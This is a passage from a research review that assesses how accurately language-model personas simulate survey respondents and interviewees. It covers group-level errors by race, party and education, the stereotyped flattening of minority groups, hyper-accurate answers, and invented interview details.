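(errors of the simple program − errors of the model) ÷ errors of the simple program

The score is 0 for both rich and poor people in the tax example, because the model makes exactly the same errors as the simple program. In the paper's own data, Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku had the best score, 0.346. It was right 72.1 percent of the time, while always giving the most common answer would have been right about 57 percent of the time.

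This problem affects two studies that look beyond the usual American polls. In *Performance and biases of Large Language Models in public opinion simulation*, Qu and Wang (2024) had GPT-3.5 simulate World Values Survey respondents from six countries. The main question was whether environmental protection or economic growth should come first. They ran each simulated respondent 100 times and wrote the prompts in the local language for Sweden, Brazil and Japan.

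They measured agreement with *Cohen's kappa*, which corrects for matches that would happen by chance:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

Kappa was 0.239 in the United States, so GPT-3.5's answers were about 24 percent of the way from chance to perfect agreement. It was 0.024 in Japan and 0.006 in South Africa, where the simulated answers were hardly better than random matching.

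Qu and Wang attribute most of the difference to culture, because kappa had a correlation of 0.971 with whether a country was Western. But only two of the six countries, the United States and Sweden, counted as Western, and a correlation across six points can easily be high for some other reason. South Africa had the lowest score, and its prompts were in English, so a language barrier is not an obvious explanation. The study can't establish why the scores differed, but it is a good reason not to assume that a simulation that works for Americans will work elsewhere.

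Within the United States, Qu and Wang found better agreement between simulated and real answers for the upper and middle classes, people with a university education and White respondents. This is limited evidence of errors by class and race because it rests on a single question, and the prompts also included people's answers to five related questions, such as whether they had given money to an ecological organisation.

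In a version with only two options, GPT-3.5 matched the choices of 66.8 percent of people when it had those five answers and 38.1 percent when it had only demographic information. Kappa fell from 0.270 to exactly 0. This would happen if the model gave everyone the same answer and only 38.1 percent of people had chosen it. If so, GPT-3.5 made no use of class, education or race on their own. The better results for richer and more educated people might only mean that their donations and other environmental attitudes predicted their choice more reliably.

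The age results also conflict with earlier work. Qu and Wang found the best agreement among older people, but Santurkar and colleagues had found that older people were among the worst represented.

In *Emulating Public Opinion*, González-Bustamante, Verelst and Cisternas (2025) generated 189,696 synthetic profiles for a study of Chile, but these were based on only 1,482 people, whom interviewers had questioned face to face in 2024. They ran each person's profile through four models, 16 questions and two kinds of prompt (1,482 × 4 × 16 × 2).

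The researchers tested for group differences in only one of the models, GPT-4o-mini. Its score was 3.4 percentage points higher for people aged 45 to 59 than for people aged 18 to 29. Its score did not differ significantly between men and women or between urban and rural areas. The researchers did not test whether accuracy varied with education or socioeconomic group, although the prompts included both.

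The study's best scores were no better than those of a program that gives everyone the same answer. GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini and Llama 4 Maverick, a model from Meta, all matched 94 percent of people's answers about trust in political parties. Their precision, which is how often a model is right when it gives a particular answer, averaged 0.88 when each answer was weighted by how many people had given it. If 94 percent of people chose one answer, a program that always gave that answer would have a precision of 0.94 for it and 0 for the others, for the same weighted average of 0.94 × 0.94 = 0.88. Both GPT models also scored the same as such a program on trust in Congress, where they matched 89 percent of people.

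On such questions, a group's score depends only on how many of its members share the most common view. Chileans of all kinds distrust political parties, so the models would look equally accurate for rich and poor even if they had learned nothing about either group. The models' higher accuracy for people aged 45 to 59 could also come partly from greater agreement within that age group.

### Race, party and small samples

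In the United States, racial differences in error are particularly hard to separate from party differences, because most Black voters are Democrats. The table uses figures from Shor and colleagues to show this. It gives GPT-3.5's average error in percentage points across the 30 policy questions, with the number of people in brackets. The last row, calculated from their figures, is the average of the three party errors, weighted by the number of people in each party.

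| | Black respondents | White respondents |
|---|---|---|
| Democrats | 20.8 (1,682) | 16.5 (4,652) |
| Independents | 18.9 (514) | 16.5 (3,803) |
| Republicans | 26.9 (121) | 29.0 (4,156) |
| Weighted average | 20.7 | 20.6 |

GPT-3.5's error was 4.3 points larger for Black Democrats than for White Democrats, and there was a smaller gap among independents. These gaps disappear in the average in the last row because 73 percent of the Black respondents were Democrats, compared with 37 percent of the White respondents, and GPT-3.5 was much more accurate about Democrats than about Republicans.

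Differences in accuracy by party can also produce a racial gap in errors. A system like THESEUS, whose errors were larger for Democrats than for Republicans, would have larger errors for Black adults even if it were equally accurate for Black and White members of each party, because Black adults are more likely to be Democrats. A study that reports errors by race without separating the parties therefore can't show whether the model is less accurate for Black people or for Democrats.

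The models in Shor and colleagues' comparison relied heavily on party to predict people's opinions, which might explain the gap among Democrats. A model that gives every Democrat the party's usual positions will be least accurate about the Democrats who most often disagree with those positions. Newer models had a similar problem with party. GPT-5 mini's median error was 10.9 points for Democrats and 19.0 for Republicans, and every model tested had a larger error for Republicans.

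The draft also warns that accuracy gets much worse for uncommon groups, such as Black Republicans. Its figures for GPT-3.5 don't support this. The error for Black Republicans was large, but slightly smaller than the error for White Republicans.

The number of Black Republicans, 121, raises a different problem. Surveys have sampling error, so even a perfect model would seem to make mistakes. If about half of a group supports a policy, the average size of these apparent mistakes is roughly

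0.8 × √(0.25 ÷ n)

where n is the number of people from that group in the human survey. This is about 1 point for 1,682 people, 3.6 points for 121 and 10 points for 15. A researcher who ranked groups by error would tend to find the smallest groups at the top even if the model were equally good at all of them. The effect is strongest when the model's real errors are small. It explains little of a 27-point error, but it could explain most of a 5-point error in a group of 100.

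A simple remedy is to compare groups of equal size. A researcher with 121 Black Republicans could repeatedly draw 121 White Republicans at random and calculate their error in the same way. Any remaining gap would be hard to blame on sample size. The estimate for the small group would be no more precise, though, so a real difference could still go unnoticed.

Other evidence on race is mixed. Pew Research Center's 2026 test found simulated surveys especially error-prone for Black adults, and Ratto found larger errors for racial and ethnic minorities. Evidence from market research is less definite. *When Can You Trust Your Synthetic Users?* (2026) describes Maier and colleagues' analysis of the method that PyMC Labs and Colgate-Palmolive used to rank products. The simulated respondents did not consistently reproduce the differences between ethnic groups, and Maier and colleagues advised against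 interpreting subgroup results.

Together, these studies are fairly good evidence that simulations are often less accurate for Black Americans than for White Americans, although Santurkar and colleagues found practically no gap. There is much weaker evidence that race itself, rather than party or sample size, explains the difference.

### A population invented by GPT-3.5

All these studies took their respondents' traits from real surveys. A researcher could instead ask the model to invent the respondents, which adds another source of error. Zhou, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *ChatGPT vs Social Surveys*, asked GPT-3.5 to draw people at random from the American population of 2020 and collected 30 samples of 200. The table compares one sample with official figures.

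| | GPT-3.5 | Official figures |
|---|---|---|
| White | 44.0% | 57.8% |
| Black | 21.0% | 12.1% |
| Hispanic | 18.0% | 18.7% |
| Asian | 14.0% | 5.9% |
| High school education or less | 23.5% | 38.9% |
| Bachelor's degree or more | 33.5% | 30.4% |

Like the sample in the table, the full set of samples had too many Black and Asian people and too few White people and people with little education. Nobody in the table's sample had left school between the ninth and twelfth grades, while 5.8 percent of real Americans had. Across the samples, 38 percent of the invented people lived in rural areas, about twice the true share.

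Zhou and colleagues also report too few people with the lowest incomes, but this finding is less certain. The official income shares in their comparison add up to only 78.5 percent, so some of them must be wrong.

GPT-3.5 produced a sample that did not match the Black share of the population, even though it gave the correct figure when asked directly. Zhou and colleagues asked it ten times, and every answer was between 12.1 and 12.4 percent.

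The study also broke education down by race. Of the invented White people, 52.3 percent had at least a bachelor's degree, well above the official share. For Black, Hispanic and Asian people, the official share fell within the range of the samples. Zhou and colleagues concluded that the model tends to exaggerate the advantages of privileged groups rather than the disadvantages of others. But a sample of 200 included only about 42 Black people, so chance alone would make the share with a degree vary by about 13 points in either direction, and the test could easily have missed a large error.

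A researcher can easily avoid this problem by taking the profiles from a census or a good survey, as Argyle and colleagues did. The model's answers would still contain the errors that the other studies in this section examine.

### What researchers leave untested

Many studies never check how accurate a model is for different groups. *Missing the Margins* (Sen, Lutz and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 211 papers, all available before December 2024, on whether language models represent people of different backgrounds. Of these, 29 percent concluded that the models were representative, 34 percent that they were partly so and 32 percent that they were not, while 5 percent reached no conclusion.

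Checking was less thorough in the favourable papers. Thirty percent of them gave only overall results, compared with 10 percent of the unfavourable ones. Among papers that called models representative on race, 47 percent did not report which racial groups were studied, versus 9 percent of those that found models unrepresentative. Of the 75 papers that didn't define the population they were about, 45 percent were favourable, compared with 22 percent of papers explicitly about the United States.

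Models probably look representative partly because researchers don't look closely, but the way Sen and colleagues classified the papers may exaggerate this effect. They counted a paper as favourable if it proposed a method for reducing bias and found that the method worked. Many of the papers without a defined population were of this kind. Such a paper could be right about its method but provide no evidence on whether simulated survey answers are accurate. Only 23 percent of the papers in the review were about simulation, and 43 percent were about models that give advice.

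Only 35 percent of the papers included what Sen and colleagues call diverse racial groups. They counted an American study as diverse only if it included Native Americans or Pacific Islanders, so a study that compared White, Black, Hispanic and Asian adults did not qualify. They also counted every study of a population outside the United States as diverse. The figure is therefore a better measure of how rarely researchers test the smallest American groups than of how often they test race at all.

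There is less research on income and class than on race or gender. Ratto found larger errors for people with lower incomes, which is the most direct recent evidence. Santurkar and colleagues' findings for two much older models agree with this. The World Values Survey results by class do too, but they add little because they cover only one question and the prompts included five extra answers. The evidence that simulations are less accurate for poorer people is consistent in direction, but it comes from few studies and gives little indication of how large the difference usually is.

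Models that are given some human answers to learn from may still be less accurate for some groups than for others. *Beyond the Mean* (2026) examines how well models can reconstruct a larger population's answers from a small pilot survey. The reconstruction was worse for some identity groups, so a researcher who runs a pilot would still need to check the results for each group.

Evidence on race combined with class is especially limited. *Necessary for What?* (2026) compares simulated answers with human ones from two American surveys, one of them about economic inequality. It covers only the group differences that the human surveys can measure reliably, which excludes many comparisons involving small groups or combinations of traits. It recommends using larger samples or deliberately recruiting more people from the groups in question.

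Human surveys would need more respondents from small subgroups to measure a model's errors for those groups precisely. If 12 percent of a survey's respondents are Black and a quarter of those have low incomes, a survey of 1,500 people includes 45 low-income Black adults. The margin of error for them is about 15 percentage points, so comparing their answers with simulated ones would reveal only very large errors. Reducing the margin to 5 points would take about 384 low-income Black adults, which means either recruiting them specially or interviewing about 12,800 people.

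## Written answers compared with those of real group members

A multiple-choice survey shows which answers people choose, but not how they explain them or what they would have said without a list of options. Researchers can study both by asking people to answer in their own words and comparing their answers with what a model writes when told to take on the same identity.

In *Large language models that replace human participants* (2024), Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson compared answers written by four models with those of 3,200 people. The study, which *Nature Machine Intelligence* published in 2025, looked for two failures. A model *misportrays* a group when it gives the answers outsiders expect of the group instead of those its members give, and *flattens* a group when it makes the members sound more alike than they are.

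### Sixteen identities and nine questions

The 16 identities covered race (Black, White and Asian people), gender (women, men and nonbinary people), race combined with gender (Black women, Black men, White women and White men), age (Baby Boomers, Millennials and Generation Z) and disability (people with ADHD, people with impaired vision and people without disabilities). The study did not compare people by income or education. For each identity, 100 members answered as themselves and 100 outsiders answered as they imagined a member would.

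One question was about what it is like to be a member of the group in America today. Two were about politics, and for these Wang and colleagues chose the topics on which real survey answers differed most between the identities being compared, such as healthcare and criminal justice for race. Three were small tasks that only some participants received. People of different races judged whether messages were offensive, and people of different genders rewrote complaints in a positive light. The last three, including one about chatbots in therapy, were used only in a separate test of how to get varied answers from a model.

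The models were GPT-3.5, GPT-4, a small Llama 2 chat model, and Wizard Vicuna Uncensored, whose developer had left moralising answers out of its training data. In the summer of 2023, the researchers used each model to generate 100 answers per identity and question. They deleted phrases such as "as a woman" from all the texts, so that two answers wouldn't match just because they named the same identity.

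### Closer to members or to outsiders

To test for misportrayal, Wang and colleagues turned every answer into an *embedding*, a list of numbers that places texts with similar meanings close together. For each of a model's 100 answers, they found the closest answer by a group member and the closest by an outsider. If the outsiders' answers were significantly closer on average, the model had misportrayed the group on that measure.

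The researchers repeated the test with five other measures. One used the average distance to all the answers instead of the distance to the closest one, and two measured similarity by shared words and phrases instead of embeddings. The remaining two compared ratings on a five-point scale, such as how hard an answer made life in America seem. People rated their own answers, and GPT-3.5 rated the models' answers.

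For each identity, six measures and four models give 24 comparisons on the question about life in America and 48 on the two political questions. The table shows in how many of these the models' answers were significantly closer to those of outsiders than to those of group members. It includes only identities for which this was true of more than half the comparisons on at least one kind of question.

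| Identity | Life in America (of 24) | Political questions (of 48) |
|---|---|---|
| White person | 23 | 15 |
| Person with impaired vision | 18 | 27 |
| Nonbinary person | 16 | 32 |
| Generation Z | no majority reported | 27 |
| Woman | no majority reported | 26 |

About one comparison in 40 would significantly favour outsiders by chance alone. Even the result for White people, 15 of 48, is well above that, although the comparisons aren't independent because all six measures use the same texts.

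Wang and colleagues reported no such majority for Black people, Asian people, men, Millennials, Baby Boomers or people with ADHD. The result for Black people is fairly informative because members' and outsiders' answers differed especially widely, so the test had a good chance of detecting misportrayal. For many other identities, the two sets of human answers barely differed, so it matters little which one a model is closer to. The small tasks showed no misportrayal for any identity.

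For example, when GPT-4 answered a question about immigration as a person with impaired vision, it mentioned "not being able to fully see the images of crowds at the border", as though such a person's views on immigration must be about their eyesight.

Wang and colleagues expected this because online text seldom states who wrote it. A sighted person may well have written a passage that mentions "a blind person", so a model prompted with that label will draw on text about blind people as well as text by them. They suggest the problem is worst for groups that outsiders mention more often than members do. White people rarely remark on their own race, while other people often discuss nonbinary and blind people. This explanation fits the table, but the study didn't test it, and outsiders also write a great deal about Black people.

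They consider misportrayal especially harmful to people whom others have long spoken for. Carers and relatives of autistic people, for instance, have pressed for medical treatment when autistic people wanted accommodation and less stigma. Researchers have also studied blindness by blindfolding sighted people.

Some of the results may be unreliable because some participants appear to have used chatbots to write their answers. One of the researchers read the answers about life in America for four identities and estimated how many participants had done so. For women, the estimate was none of the members and 8 of the 100 outsiders; for nonbinary people, 2 and 6; for men, 5 and 0; and for Millennials, 7 and 4. The models appeared to misportray women and nonbinary people, the two identities for which, by this estimate, more outsiders than members had used a chatbot. A few chatbot answers would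 hardly change an average distance, but they could easily be the closest match to most of what a model writes.

Outsiders' answers may also seem closer because they vary less. The average squared distance between a model's answers and a group's answers is

(distance between the two averages)² + variance of the model's answers + variance of the group's answers

Members' answers may well vary more than outsiders' answers, since members can write about their own lives. That extra variation would increase the model's measured distance from members, so the model would count as closer to outsiders even if its average were equally far from both groups' averages. This could affect every measure except the difference in average ratings.

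This objection does not undermine the result for White people. Only one of their 24 comparisons failed, so the difference in average ratings must have favoured outsiders in at least three of the four models. For nonbinary people and people with impaired vision, the totals on the same question would be possible even if the difference favoured outsiders in none of the models.

### Less variety than people

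Wang and colleagues' test for flattening, which doesn't need outsiders, compared how much a model's 100 answers differed from each other with how much the members' 100 answers did. It used four measures: the share of words and two-word phrases that were rare in the other answers, the average distance between embeddings, the total variance of the embeddings, and how many of the five ratings appeared at least once.

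Nearly every model's answers varied less than people's for nearly every identity and measure. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 typically covered only three of the five possible ratings in 100 answers. GPT-3.5 rated the models' answers and may have avoided some points on the scale, but the measures based on text don't have this problem and also show less variation.

When the models answered as nonbinary people, they often wrote about others ignoring their pronouns, as if all nonbinary people faced this difficulty. The real participants varied more. One used both "he" and "they", and another wrote about who other people think "qualifies" as nonbinary. Wang and colleagues are most concerned about flattening when it affects groups that others already portray as all alike, and when a single label hides differences within a group, such as those between Black and White women.

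*A Penny for Your Prompts* (2026) reports a similar lack of variety in an experiment on survey respondents who use chatbots. Participants explained how drone operators should handle their data. The typical AI-written answer covered four themes and the typical human answer only one, yet the AI-written answers were more alike, with an average similarity of 0.535 compared with 0.347 for the human answers. A reader might therefore think a single AI-written answer richer than a human one, and would notice the lack of variety only after reading many. The AI-written answers also misrepresented people's priorities: 29.6 percent of people wanted their data deleted, but only 11.1 percent of the AI-written answers included this request.

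Wang and colleagues attribute flattening to cross-entropy, the usual score for a model's predictions during training, which they argue rewards the most likely text. This explanation is at best incomplete. Cross-entropy is the average of −log(*p*), where *p* is the probability that the model gave to the text that came next. If 60 percent of writers continue a sentence one way and 40 percent another, a model that predicts 60 and 40 percent has a loss of 0.67. A model that predicts 99 and 1 percent has a loss of 1.85, which is much worse. Cross-entropy therefore penalises a model for leaving out the minority. Instruction tuning is another possible cause, but all four models had received some, so the study can't separate its effect from that of cross-entropy.

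Flattening within groups can also make differences between groups look larger. *When Synthetic Users Fail* (2026) reports that political views explain about 10 percent of the variation in Americans' attitudes to gender roles, but 60 to 69 percent of the variation in simulated answers. This share is the variation between groups divided by the total variation, so it rises when members of each group become more alike, even if the gap between groups stays the same. But flattening alone would have to remove about 94 percent of the variation within groups to raise the share from 10 to 65 percent, so the models probably exaggerated the gaps as well.

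### Which groups come out most alike

Wang and colleagues found flattening almost everywhere, including for White people and men. In *Large Language Models Portray Socially Subordinate Groups as More Homogeneous*, Lee, Montgomery and Lai (2024) asked whether flattening is worse for some groups than for others. They had GPT-3.5 write 52,000 texts of about 30 words each about African, Asian, Hispanic and White American men and women, in 13 formats such as biographies and funny stories. They then compared every pair among the 500 texts from each prompt, which gave 124,750 pairs per prompt.

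Texts about African Americans were more alike than texts about White Americans by 0.33 standard deviations. The gap was 0.31 for Asian Americans and 0.18 for Hispanic Americans. Texts about women were more alike than texts about men by only 0.037 standard deviations. If similarity roughly follows a bell curve, a random pair of texts about African Americans would be more alike than a random pair about White Americans in about 60 percent of comparisons. For women and men, the figure would be about 51 percent. That difference is too small to matter much, although it is statistically significant with 13 million pairs.

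GPT-3.5 wrote about hardship more often when the subject belonged to a minority, which explains part of the racial gap. But Lee and colleagues still found a gap when they analyzed the texts about hardship and the other texts separately.

The finding may depend on how researchers measure similarity. *Probability of Differentiation Reveals Brittleness of Homogeneity Bias in Large Language Models* (2024) points out that most earlier studies relied on encoder models, which produce embeddings and could have biases of their own. In this study, GPT-4 instead gave single words or expressions for 18 features of situations, and the paper describes the bias as brittle. Lee and colleagues had checked their result with six other versions of their measure, all of which used encoders.

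Their study also had no human texts, so it couldn't show how much real people in these groups vary. In *A Tale of Two Identities*, Narayanan Venkit, Li and colleagues (2026) compared human answers with those of newer models. They asked 126 Americans six questions about themselves, such as what their average day is like, and had GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and DeepSeek v2.5 answer as people with matching traits. The table shows the diversity of the answers, based on distances between embeddings, when the prompt gave only the person's race. The last column is calculated from the other two.

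| Group | People | Models | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|
| White | 1.917 | 1.684 | 12% |
| African American or Black | 1.878 | 1.388 | 26% |
| Asian | 1.857 | 1.110 | 40% |
| Hispanic or Latino | 1.974 | 1.190 | 40% |
| American Indian or Alaska Native | 1.905 | 1.101 | 42% |

The human scores are nearly twice the maximum the paper's formula allows, so the scale must differ from the one it describes. The groups can still be compared if every score uses the same scale. People's answers varied about equally in all five groups, so the models' lower variety for minorities doesn't reflect a real difference. Some shortfall in variety is inevitable when every Asian persona has the same prompt while the 26 Asian participants differ in age and job. The same is true for White personas, but their shortfall was much smaller.

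Adding age, gender, occupation, nationality and relationship status to the prompt narrowed the overall gap in diversity by about a third, but the stereotypes remained. Words such as "abuela" and "salsa" distinguished the models' Hispanic personas, while those that distinguished the real Hispanic participants included "technical", "science" and "learning".

This is good evidence that flattening continued in models from 2024 and was worse for minorities. It is not evidence about misportrayal, because no outsiders wrote answers.

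The evidence on 2026 models is less direct because it comes from stories, not survey answers, and the stories have no human counterpart. *StereoTales* (Le Jeune, Duchesne and colleagues, 2026) collected about 650,000 stories from 23 models, including Claude 4.6 Opus and GPT-5.4. Each prompt fixed one trait of the main character, and the researchers recorded which other traits the model added. All 23 models disproportionately gave nonbinary characters jobs in the arts and creative industries. Human raters judged between 20 and 45 of each model's associations to be harmful, and more capable models did no better. These results make it unlikely that newer models have stopped stereotyping the people they are told to portray.

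### Names, temperature and other personas

Wang and colleagues tested whether an *identity-coded name*, one that Americans associate with a particular group, works better than a label. Online text is linked to its author's name more often than to the author's race, so a name might lead a model towards text by members of the group. They chose two names for each combination of race and gender, such as Darnell Pierre for a Black man and Emily Miller for a White woman.

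On the questions about life in America and politics, using names in the prompt often moved the models' answers for Black women and men closer to what members of those groups wrote, though not all the way. Llama 2's answers for Black men were among the exceptions, and names helped less for White people. The prompt with names also had a different instruction, "Speak exactly like you are" the person instead of "Speak from the perspective of" the group. In a separate check, a similar change of wording noticeably altered GPT-3.5's answers, so the names may not explain all of the improvement.

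*The Prompt Makes the Person(a)* (Lutz, Sen and colleagues, 2025) found that names also reduced stereotyping in five newer open models. The models wrote self-descriptions as people of 15 combinations of race and gender, and the researchers counted the words that were significantly more common in a group's descriptions than in those of White or male personas. Nonbinary, Hispanic and Middle Eastern personas tended to have more of these words and less varied descriptions. Names lowered the count in all five models, as did an interview format in which the persona states its race and gender in reply to an interviewer's questions.

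Some names had unintended effects. One model turned a surname common among Black Americans into "Mr. Jeanbaptiste, a 35-year-old history enthusiast from Paris".

A less encouraging explanation is that names reduce stereotyping because they give the model less information about race. *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias* (2026) examines how models adapt their responses to cues about a person's race. The responses for Black and White people were almost identical when the cue was a name, with a correlation of about 0.99, compared with about 0.89 for explicit labels. If a model barely responds to a name, it will produce fewer stereotypes about Black people, but it also won't be simulating Black people.

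Raising the temperature, which makes answers more random, did not prevent flattening when Wang and colleagues tested GPT-4 at settings of 1.0, 1.2 and 1.4. At 1.4, its answers contained as many rare words and phrases as people's, but only because they had become gibberish, and they were still less varied in meaning. Differences between groups in how varied the answers are don't seem to come from this kind of randomness. Lee (2025, *Token Sampling Uncertainty Does Not Explain Homogeneity Bias in Large Language Models*) found that six models' uncertainty about the next word was about the same whichever group they wrote about.

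A researcher who only wants a wide range of ideas, for example to find problems with a new app, may not need demographic personas. Wang and colleagues compared demographic personas with ones based on political views, Myers-Briggs personality types, star signs, and short descriptions that mention details like a pet cat. All four models could reach their widest range of answers without demographic personas. The short descriptions produced the widest range in three of the models, partly because the models repeated details from the prompt. Using such personas is a sensible way to get varied ideas, but the answers don't show what any real population thinks.

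### Similar wording and similar opinions

Embeddings measure how similar two texts are, not whether their writers agree. Two supporters of stricter gun laws may write very different answers if one describes a shooting and the other discusses the constitution. A supporter and an opponent may write similar answers if both discuss the constitution.

Lutz and colleagues' results show that language models can match a group's opinions relatively closely and still portray its members in stock terms. In addition to describing themselves in the role of different personas, the models answered 100 survey questions from Pew Research Center. The most accurate model, OLMo-2-7B, had an average distance of about 0.12 from Black people's real answers and 0.15 to 0.16 from White people's, where lower is better. Yet the models' self-descriptions for Black personas relied heavily on words such as "strength"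 and "resilience".

Using names instead of ordinary labels had reduced the stereotyped words, but it made no difference to OLMo-2-7B's survey answers, whose average distance was 0.14 either way. The interview format lowered the distance to 0.12, but only when the persona's race and gender were stated explicitly. So a researcher who wants accurate survey answers can't choose a prompt by how natural or unprejudiced the text sounds.

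The human answers have limits too. Wang and colleagues recruited through Prolific, and 100 of its users can't represent everyone who shares an identity. Of the nonbinary participants, 80 identified as White and 81 were under 35, and 91 of the Baby Boomers identified as White. People who don't use the internet couldn't take part. The impaired vision category is especially broad because it includes both colour-blind and blind people. If many of the participants were colour-blind, GPT-4's remark about not seeing the crowds at the border would be wrong about most of this sample, though some blind people might have written something similar.

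## Factual knowledge and invented life details

Many studies ask people what they know or what has happened to them. A hospital may want to know whether patients understand a leaflet, and a sociologist may want to hear how someone lost a job. A simulated participant can go wrong by answering correctly where the real person would make a mistake, or by describing events that never happened to anyone.

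### Answers that are too accurate

Aher, Arriaga and Kalai demonstrated the problem of excess knowledge in *Using Large Language Models to Simulate Multiple Humans and Replicate Human Subject Studies* (2023). They proposed "Turing Experiments", in which a model must reproduce the results of a study with many participants instead of passing for one person in conversation. One of their four experiments concerned the wisdom of crowds, the finding that the average of many people's guesses is often closer to the truth than most of the individual guesses. The simulated participants answered numerical general-knowledge questions, such as what the melting point of aluminium is.

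Few people know that aluminium melts at about 660°C, and guesses vary widely. In the larger and more heavily tuned models, most simulated participants gave the correct figure. Aher and colleagues called this *hyper-accuracy distortion* and also found it in ChatGPT and GPT-4.

A simulation like this has no crowd effect left to study. For any set of guesses,

(error of the average guess)² = average squared error of the guesses − variance of the guesses

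Suppose three people guess how many bones an adult has, and they answer 100, 200 and 330. The correct number is 206. The average guess is 210, which has a squared error of 16, while the average squared error of the individual guesses is about 8,883. The difference, about 8,867, is the variance of the guesses. If three simulated participants all answer 206, both errors and the variance are zero. Their average is more accurate than the human one, so a researcher who looked only at averages might count the simulation as a success.

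Hyper-accuracy can also occur when researchers take only the model's most likely answer for each persona. Even if only 30 percent of people know a number, it will be the most common answer when the rest scatter their guesses over dozens of other numbers.

Language models can also give nearly identical answers to questions that have no correct answer. In *Diminished Diversity-of-Thought in a Standard Large Language Model* (2024), Park, Schoenegger and Zhu gave GPT-3.5 the materials of 14 studies from Many Labs 2, a large project that repeated psychology experiments with people. They could not analyse six of the studies because the model gave the same or almost the same answers across separate runs to questions about topics such as political orientation, economic preferences and moral philosophy. Statistical tests compare a difference with the spread of the answers, so they need some spread.

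Park and colleagues named this the "correct answer" effect. It persisted in one follow-up that changed the demographic details in the prompt. Most of the uniform answers also stayed the same when the researchers changed the order of the options, but GPT-3.5 chose a conservative identity in 99.6 percent of runs with the original order and a liberal one in 99.3 percent with the order reversed. Either order alone would have suggested that the model had a firm political identity.

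These models are old, and newer ones have more factual knowledge that could show in their answers. Smith found that Pew's simulated respondents made some answers look nearly universal, which suggests that too little variety was still a problem in 2026. This finding is weaker evidence of hyper-accuracy, because people can also agree on a wrong answer.

### Why the error is larger for people with less schooling

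Real people's knowledge is patchy. When Pew Research Center (2023) gave 5,101 American adults nine questions about digital topics, the median score was five. Most people knew what website cookies do, but far fewer recognised an example of two-factor authentication, a login that requires a second proof of identity.

Scores also rise with education. On an American science quiz reported by IFLScience, people with postgraduate degrees averaged four points more than people with no more than a high school education. A question about the main ingredients of antacids seems to have been the hardest, with 39 percent of people answering correctly. Pew Research Center's *Adults with college degrees are more likely to correctly answer factual questions* reports a similar pattern in political knowledge, based on a September 2025 survey.

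A model that supplies the same share of each person's missing knowledge would hide much of the gap between education groups. Suppose graduates can answer 80 percent of the questions in a quiz and people who left school early can answer 40 percent. If the model supplies the correct answer to three-quarters of the questions each person would have missed, the simulated scores would be 95 and 85 percent, and the gap would shrink from 40 percentage points to 10.

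| | Real score | Simulated score | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Graduates | 80% | 95% | 15 points |
| People who left school early | 40% | 85% | 45 points |
| Gap | 40 points | 10 points | |

If the model corrects a share *s* of each group's wrong answers, the simulated gap between the groups is (1 − *s*) times the real gap. Even if the model contains no prejudice about the less educated group, the error is three times as large for that group because its members had three times as many wrong answers to correct.

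The hospital with the leaflet would then find that nearly all its simulated patients understood how many tablets to take. It might print the leaflet unchanged, even though the simulation was least accurate for the patients most likely to misread it. A ministry that wanted to know whether poor families had heard of a new benefit could make the same mistake and decide that the benefit needed no advertising.

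The size of this effect in practice is uncertain because few studies have tested it directly by education level. Aher and colleagues identified their simulated participants by title and surname, so their results can't show whether a persona with less schooling would have made more mistakes. Researchers could test this inexpensively by giving the same new quiz to people and to personas with matching education, then checking how much of the gap between education levels in people's scores also appeared in the personas' scores. The quiz would have to be new because a model may have learned how each group scored on an old one.

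### Interviews with people who don't exist

Qualitative researchers interview people partly to learn about things they wouldn't have thought to ask in a questionnaire. In *Simulacrum of Stories* (2025), Kapania, Agnew and colleagues had 19 of these researchers interview a language model and talk about the experience. Each researcher described a participant for the model to play and then questioned it. The researchers tried an average of 2.36 descriptions per session, as Hazra, Clark and colleagues (2026) note in *UNEXPECTEDPARROTS*.

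The researchers were sceptical at first and were surprised that the model's answers contained narratives similar to those they had heard in their own work. After several rounds of questions they were less impressed. The answers lacked context and what qualitative researchers call *palpability*, the concrete detail that ties an account to particular people and events. A general description of how tiring it is to care for a sick parent will sound right to anyone who has studied carers, because so many carers have given one.

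Follow-up questions don't solve this. If a delivery driver mentions losing a day's pay because an app froze, an interviewer can ask which day it was and what the company did about it. A real driver can answer from memory, whereas a model's answers, however long, only have to fit the conversation so far. They add detail to the story without making it better evidence that apps freeze or that companies withhold pay.

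Real interviewees also forget, exaggerate and sometimes lie, but an interviewer can check a driver's story against payslips or colleagues' accounts. No such evidence exists for a simulated driver. If 5 of 20 simulated drivers describe a frozen app, the researcher learns that the model is fairly likely to generate that story, but nothing about how many real drivers have experienced it.

It is also weak evidence that a model's output resembles earlier interviews. Rossi, Harrison and Shklovski (2024), in *The Problems of LLM-generated Data in Social Science Research*, warn that researchers may interpret the output by naively comparing it with what they already know about a setting. This comparison favours familiar stories, but researchers usually do another interview to hear something new.

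Rossi and colleagues also describe how easily readers attribute feelings to the source of a text. One team simulated users of a social media site to see which designs made posts more toxic, and wrote that the simulated users were responding to posts that "trigger or upset them". The team assumed an emotion, but the simulation involved no real users and showed only that the model had produced more hostile text.

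The 19 researchers in Kapania and colleagues' study knew that they were questioning a model, and as professional interviewers they had a reason to find a replacement inadequate. The study also collected their judgements instead of counting false details. It is good evidence of what experienced interviewers find lacking in simulated interviews, but it doesn't show how often a simulated interview would lead to a wrong conclusion.

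### A writing task with 30 people

A small case study shows how a simulation can lead to the wrong conclusion when participants must perform a task instead of describing it. *A comparison of human and LLM-simulated participants in a writing style task* (Gröner and Chiou, 2026) tested software designed to learn a user's writing style. The software used GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, to summarise a Wikipedia article. The user then revised the summary to suit an audience, such as young children watching television or busy managers.

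One version of the software did not learn from users' revisions. Another used the last five revisions as examples, and a third kept a running list of the user's preferences. If either method of learning worked, users should have needed to change less over time.

When GPT-4o also played the user, both methods beat the version without learning after one revision, but they improved no further over the rest of the 20-article simulation. The method based on examples produced no significant improvement for human participants, who each revised ten summaries. The list of preferences seemed to help, but all eight people who used that version appeared to be only cutting sentences. Gröner and Chiou suspect that its slow loading had tired people and left mostly those who made little effort. They concluded from the human experiment that neither method was worth the extra computing, which contradicts the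 simulation's results.

The revised summaries for children show some of the reasons.

| Average for a revised summary | People | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Length in tokens (words or parts of words) | 87.6 | 157.3 |
| Reading ease (higher is easier) | 63.6 | 76.8 |
| Different tokens as a share of all tokens | 0.75 | 0.66 |

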